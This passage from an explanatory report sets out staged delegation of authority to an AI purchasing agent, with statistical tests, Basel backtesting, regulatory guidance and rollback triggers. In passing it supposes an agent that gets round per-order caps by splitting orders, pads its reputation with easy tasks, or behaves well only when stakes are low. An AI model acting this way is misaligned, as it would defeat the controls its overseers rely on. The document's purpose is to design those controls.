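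Agreement with human judges was also a poor guide. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a crude rule that checked for risky words. It agreed with the three human annotators more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of 48 pairs of scenarios that were meant to differ in one important respect, such as whether the action could be undone. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agreed with the annotators more often than any other model, but it was no less willing to act when the stakes were higher.

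The annotators were computer science students who often disagreed, so the benchmark can't establish how often an agent should ask. The benchmark's most useful result for the distributor doesn't depend on the annotators' judgments. When Pochampally gave three of the models explicit written rules, they were right at least 97% of the time, and every error they made in applying the rules was an unnecessary question. A limit such as "refer any change of more than a third to a buyer" should therefore work much better than an instruction to ask when an order seems risky.

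Even so, these tests are too short to justify relying on the model alone. GPT-5.6 Luna made no errors in 192 trials with explicit rules. By the zero-failure bound, its error rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 40 of the distributor's 2,600 orders a year, and higher if the trials were alike. The purchasing software should also check the limit and reject any order that exceeds it.

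## Granting authority in steps and taking it back

Staged delegation means widening a system's authority in steps, each with its own evidence standard and grounds for withdrawal. For example, if the distributor's purchasing software rejects orders above a limit, the distributor can set that limit low at first and raise it later. The distributor gets part of the savings while still collecting evidence, and early mistakes cost it less.

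Giving an AI system more authority should take more evidence than taking authority away. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026) sets out a four-tier framework for office teams that work with AI. A type of task moves up the tiers after three, five and then eight work cycles without a critical error. A single critical error moves it down at once, and any team member can order the move down without approval. The required cycle counts are low, since by the zero-failure bound, eight clean cycles are compatible with a critical error in up to 31% of cycles. Bara describes the counts as estimates that still need testing. The framework also keeps tasks with grave consequences in the second tier or below, where a person reviews every output however good the record is.

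Under the break-even rule, the distributor should suspend its system for four weeks if doing so lowers the chance of a supply failure by more than 1 in 625. That threshold is the 8,000 dollars in savings lost during the suspension divided by the 5 million dollars a failure would cost. Because the threshold is so low, a warning sign can justify suspension even if it is usually a false alarm, provided the buyers can take over.

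### Four stages for the distributor

The next table gives one possible plan. The numbers are invented, but the distributor should write down its own before the first stage begins.

| Stage | Limit on a single decision | Evidence for moving up | Event that moves the system down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow operation | No order takes effect | 26 new weeks that rule out an average loss above 3,000 dollars a week; no supply failure in 300 simulated strikes | None, as this is the lowest stage |
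| Proposals | A buyer approves every order | 26 more weeks with the same result, scored on the orders as the system first wrote them | A missing or false entry in the system's log |
| Narrow authority | Gloves and similar products only; a change of up to a third and up to 5,000 dollars | A sequential test that shows average savings above zero | An order that gets past a limit, or a shortage that the reorder rule would have avoided |
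| Wide authority | Up to 50,000 dollars for the same products; for saline, never less than the rule orders | No higher stage; the authority lapses after a year unless the distributor renews it | Two saline near misses, or three disrupted weeks, in one quarter |

The first two stages show only that the system is not much worse than the rule, which is enough to justify a trial with gloves. Wide authority also covers saline, but the argument that this is safe doesn't depend on the system's record with gloves, because the system may only add to the rule's saline orders.

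A dollar cap limits how much the system can overspend, but not the harm from a shortage. Leaving out 100 cases of saline might save a few hundred dollars but could close an operating theatre. The distributor therefore needs a minimum quantity for critical products as well as a spending cap.

The system can also easily get around a cap on each order without intending to. Ten orders of 5,000 dollars to the same supplier have the same effect as one order of 50,000. *Toward a Science of Intent* makes the general point that steps an organisation permits one at a time can be impermissible as a sequence. The distributor could add a weekly cap of 20,000 dollars on total changes. If a buyer might take four weeks to notice a problem, the system could misspend up to 80,000 dollars, or 40 weeks of average savings, before anyone stopped it. With faster review, the distributor could set a higher weekly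 cap without risking a larger loss.

Events are a better basis than averages for reducing a system's authority, since a fall in savings can take more than a year to detect. But events can also cluster by chance. If saline near misses normally happen once every 40 weeks, there is about a 4% chance of two in the same quarter, so a trigger set at that level would give a false alarm roughly every six years. If the system doubles the rate of near misses, the chance of an alarm in any quarter is still only 14%. The distributor needs several triggers because each will miss many real problems.

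Reducing the system's authority stops it from placing new orders but doesn't cancel those already with suppliers. Tomašev and colleagues argue that urgent failures need responses prepared in advance. The distributor could keep a list of open orders by product, so that a buyer can check saline first and gloves last.

### Checking a record until it passes

A manager eager to finish a stage may test the record every quarter and stop as soon as it passes. Each test has a 5% chance of approving a system that saves nothing, but over three years of quarterly tests, such a system has about an 18% chance of passing at least once. The chance would be 46% if the twelve tests used separate records, but each test reuses the data from earlier weeks. If testing can continue indefinitely, a useless system will eventually pass, because its average keeps fluctuating and will at some point exceed any fixed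 number of standard errors.

One remedy is to use a stricter threshold at every check. With 12 equally spaced checks, requiring savings of about 2.3 standard errors instead of 1.645 keeps the total chance of a false approval at 5%. The distributor must choose the number of checks in advance.

The statistician Abraham Wald developed a more efficient method during the Second World War. Suppose an override wins if it costs less than the rule's order would have, and the distributor wants to distinguish a 55% win rate from a 50% one. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.55 / 0.50, or 1.1, after each win and by 0.45 / 0.50, or 0.9, after each loss. The score is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the record is at a win rate of 55% than at 50%. For false approval and false rejection rates of 5%, the distributor approves the system when the score reaches 0.95 / 0.05,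 or 19, rejects it when the score falls to 1/19, and continues the test in between.

Wald's test needs about 530 decisions on average if the true win rate is either 50% or 55%, while a fixed-sample test with the same error rates needs about 1,080. Wald's test usually needs fewer because it stops early when the results are clear. For example, 31 straight wins would be enough for approval. If the true rate is about 52.5%, halfway between the two, the average rises to about 860 decisions, and a single trial can run longer than the fixed-sample test.

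The method also works for savings measured in dollars. The fixed test described earlier needed 155 weeks to detect a saving of 2,000 dollars a week. A sequential test with the same error rates would take about 100 weeks on average if the system saves that much, and about 70 if it saves nothing.

Dollars are the safer measure because a win rate ignores the size of wins and losses. A system that gains 40 dollars on 55% of its orders and loses 60 on the rest loses an average of 5 dollars per order. A distributor that counts wins may also be tempted to treat every order as independent. If the system changes all 50 orders each week, 530 decisions take less than 11 weeks. But with the earlier correlation of 0.1 between orders in the same week, the distributor would need about 63 weeks to collect as much information as 530 independent decisions provide.

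### Tests that allow stopping at any time

Wald's error rates hold only if the distributor continues until the score reaches one of the two boundaries, but a budget may run out or a supplier may withdraw its product before then. Other tests remain valid whenever and for whatever reason someone stops, and they are easiest to understand as bets.

Wald's score changes just as an observer's money would if the observer started with one dollar and bet on every decision, gaining 10% after a win and losing 10% after a loss. If the true win rate is 50%, the game is fair, since the average of 1.1 and 0.9 is 1, and no rule for when to stop can raise the expected amount above one dollar. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 20, because a higher chance would push the expected amount above one dollar. If the distributor approves the system only at 20 dollars, it can check the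 score every day for ten years and still have at most a 5% chance of approving a useless system.

This freedom adds little delay when the bet suits the system's true win rate. At a true win rate of 55%, the score takes about 600 decisions on average to reach 20. At 52%, the same bet is too large, and the score tends to shrink even though the system is better than the rule. To guard against this, the observer can split the first dollar between bets designed for win rates of 52%, 55% and 60% and add up the results. The combined bet is still a fair game if the system is no better than the rule. Because orders in the same week are correlated, the distributor should place one bet per week on their combined result.

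### The Basel backtest

Bank regulators already withdraw a model's approval on the basis of its record. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach* lets banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they must hold against trading losses. The model produces a daily loss estimate that the bank's actual loss should exceed on only 1% of days. Each day with a larger loss counts as an exception, so a sound model averages 2.5 exceptions in 250 trading days, or about a year.

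The number of exceptions determines which of three zones the bank is in. The last three columns of the table show how often models of different quality fall in each zone, using probabilities from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| Zone (exceptions in 250 days) | Consequence | Sound model | Twice as many exceptions as stated | Three times as many |
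|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green (0–4) | Capital multiplier stays at 1.5 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Amber (5–9) | Multiplier rises to between 1.70 and 1.92 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
| Red (10 or more) | Multiplier rises to 2, or the bank loses use of the model | Under 0.1% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

About one sound model in nine leaves the green zone in a year, while a model that understates the frequency of large losses by half stays there 44% of the time. The Committee rejected a single pass mark because none keeps both kinds of error low. The amber zone is a sensible compromise, as it makes a doubtful model more expensive to use without banning it. The distributor could similarly halve the system's caps after an ambiguous result and suspend it only after a clear failure.

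The rules for individual trading desks are more abrupt. A desk with more than 12 exceptions in 12 months must use the regulator's standard formula instead of the bank's model. A desk can also lose its model by failing a test that compares the profits its risk model implies with those from the bank's pricing systems. To get the model back, the desk must do well on that test and have stayed within the exception limit for the past 12 months.

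Two smaller rules would suit AI agents. A day on which the bank cannot calculate the result counts as an exception, so the bank never benefits from a gap in its records. The bank must also count exceptions twice, once with its actual trading results and once as if its positions had stayed the same all day, and the higher count applies. Profits from trading during the day therefore cannot hide a bad estimate.

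The backtest still leaves out much of what matters for an agent with discretion. It tests an estimate of risk, not a choice of what to buy, and it counts a loss slightly above the estimate the same as one that ruins the bank. Its probabilities assume that daily results are independent. Repeated use also produces more false alarms: over five separate years, a sound model has a 44% chance of leaving the green zone at least once. A bank collects 250 results in a year, but a distributor that scores weekly totals would need almost five years to collect as many.

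### Guidance and law in late 2026

General guidance on models is much less specific than the backtest. In April 2026, American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Under it, banks generally validate a model before its first use, compare its output with real outcomes and watch for changes in conditions. It also warns that using a model beyond its original purpose adds risk, and every new stage of delegation involves such use. But the guidance sets no thresholds, and regulators will not criticize a bank solely for ignoring it. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly.

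One of those regulators, the OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap in November by giving its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of what it calls "Super Intelligence". According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026), the framework describes four risk tiers and places a system in a high tier because of its autonomy and the consequences of its actions, rather than its sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may pose more risk than an advanced model that drafts internal memos. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should consider how they would suspend a system and reverse harmful actions.

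The framework creates no new requirements. Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) notes that it mostly describes what a bank "may" or "could" do. Greenberg Traurig reports that it has no required scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier. Neither document gives a number of correct payments an agent must make before it can act alone.

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties cover only systems that it classes as high-risk. *The Evidence Ladder* (2025), a proposal for matching evidence to stakes, lists employment, education, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee, override and stop the system, and Article 72 requires the provider to monitor its performance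 after sale. Under an amendment that took effect in July 2026, these duties start on 2 December 2027 for systems in the high-risk areas and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An ordering system for hospital supplies probably falls outside these categories, although its mistakes could harm patients. Even for systems the Act covers, these articles don't specify how accurate a system must be, what baseline to use or when a provider should narrow an agent's authority, so the distributor has to set those terms itself.

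### Proposals from 2026

Several recent proposals go further than the regulators and address different parts of the problem. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, start with whether to use an agent at all. Their Agency Justification Record requires a team to explain why a simpler design would not do, and to state beforehand what measured gain would justify the agent. In one example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges must reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. In another, a code-review agent fails the assessment, so the team uses a simpler tool.

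Fixing the threshold in advance is the most useful part, but the number of cases should be chosen just as carefully. An agent whose true reduction in delays is exactly 20% would miss the target about half the time, whether the trial had 90 episodes or 9,000. If the average delay is ten hours, with a standard deviation of ten hours, an agent that achieves nothing would meet the delay target in about 3% of 90-episode trials. The example test would therefore rarely pass a useless agent, but it would often fail a good one. The requirement to consider simpler designs would matter more for the distributor, because a better ordering rule accounted for most of the improvement in the JD.com study of InventoryBench.

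Arora and colleagues then sort an agent's actions into those it may take alone, those that need a person's approval and those it may never take. The discharge agent may read patients' charts but may never sign a discharge order. *Toward a Science of Intent* sets a similar boundary, called a delegation envelope, using conditions instead of a list. A travel-booking agent could rebook a domestic flight by itself if the fare rises by no more than 200 dollars and the cabin stays the same. The paper also proposes ways to measure whether an agent respects its envelope, including the share of unauthorised actions it takes without asking and the share of permitted cases it refers to a person. An organisation should look at both, since an agent that asks about everything would score perfectly on the first.

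Tomašev and colleagues explain in more detail than either of these proposals how authority should grow with experience. Under their plan, an agent with little reputation would face caps on transactions and compulsory oversight, while one with a strong reputation would work with few interruptions. Software would automatically cancel an agent's permissions if its reputation fell suddenly or its behaviour looked abnormal. They warn that an agent could build up a good reputation by accepting only easy tasks, so they suggest separate credentials for each kind of work. For the distributor, that means a good record with gloves should earn a wider limit only for gloves.

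The three proposals could work together, with the first setting the test, the second the limits and the third the changes over time. None comes with evidence that it works. Arora and colleagues consulted two experienced practitioners and name a trial on real systems as the next step. *Toward a Science of Intent* reports no experiments, and Tomašev and colleagues present a design. Bara leaves field studies to future work. The case for staged delegation therefore rests on the calculation that it limits losses and on practice in other fields, such as the trials a new medicine has to pass.

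### Small stakes and large ones

The most serious objection to granting authority in steps is that a system might behave well only when little is at stake. Such a system would pass every early stage, so a clean record at those stages would not change the odds that a system is sound.

Granting authority in stages limits the losses if the system's judgment gets worse as orders grow. If the distributor never more than doubles the cap on an order, the first bad order can waste at most twice the largest amount that the system has already handled well. Raising the cap from 5,000 dollars to 5 million this way takes ten steps, or five years at 26 weeks per step. This is slow, but it gives the distributor several chances to notice the problem while the losses are small.

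The reply fails where the first bad decision can be a disaster. Granting authority in small steps doesn't make it safe to let the system cut saline orders, because a supply failure is never small. For those decisions the distributor has to rely on the minimum order and the protected reserve.

### Buyers out of practice

Each reduction in the system's authority returns work to people, who may no longer be good at it. Bara refers to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, as do Tomašev and colleagues. The more reliable an automatic system is, the less practice its operators get, and the less able they are to step in when it fails. Neither work estimates how quickly buyers would lose their skill, so the distributor would have to measure it.

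Suspending the system also costs more if the distributor has let its buyers' skills fade. Suppose that four weeks of ordering by out-of-practice buyers adds a 1 in 500 chance of a supply failure. That costs an average of 10,000 dollars, on top of the 8,000 in lost savings. Suspension is then worthwhile only if it removes more than a 1 in 278 chance of the system causing a failure, instead of 1 in 625.

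Bara's remedy is to schedule regular periods in which people work without AI. Each quarter, the distributor could draw five of its 50 products by lottery and have buyers order them unaided. If the savings from the system are spread evenly across products, this costs about 200 dollars a week. It also provides a new randomized comparison between the buyers and the system, which the distributor would want anyway. Ordering in ordinary weeks won't prepare buyers for a port strike, so they should also work through the simulated strikes that the distributor uses to test the system.

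Bara suggests planting known errors among the outputs that reviewers check, to test whether they still notice mistakes. If a buyer catches 14 of 20 planted errors, her true detection rate is probably between 46% and 88%, so a small test can reveal only a severe decline. Before the order goes out, the distributor has to remove any planted errors she missed. Bara expects companies under pressure to drop such checks first, which is when they need them most.

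### Authority that only grows

Organisations may widen a system's authority more readily than they narrow it, because widening saves money immediately, while the benefit of narrowing is that it prevents a disaster. Bara expects pressure for productivity to increase delegation, and observes that oversight becomes harder to justify the better a system appears to work. There is little direct evidence of how strong this tendency is.

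Automatic triggers help because they withdraw authority without anyone having to argue for it. A trading desk with 13 exceptions loses permission to use its model even if its managers are sure the year was unlucky. An expiry date goes further because the system loses its authority after a set period, such as a year, unless its supporters show that it still deserves it. Someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings should decide whether to renew it.

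The yearly renewal test should only have to rule out an average loss of more than 3,000 dollars a week. A system that truly saves 2,000 dollars a week would pass this test about 97% of the time, but it would fail more than half the time if the distributor required proof of savings. The event triggers would still apply between renewals.

The distributor also cannot withdraw authority in practice if it has dismissed the people who would take over. Keeping an extra buyer might cost 1,200 dollars a week, which would reduce the net saving from 2,000 dollars to 800. The break-even limit would then fall from one added supply failure in 2,500 weeks to one in 6,250. A distributor that leaves this cost out will overstate both the savings from delegation and the risk those savings justify.
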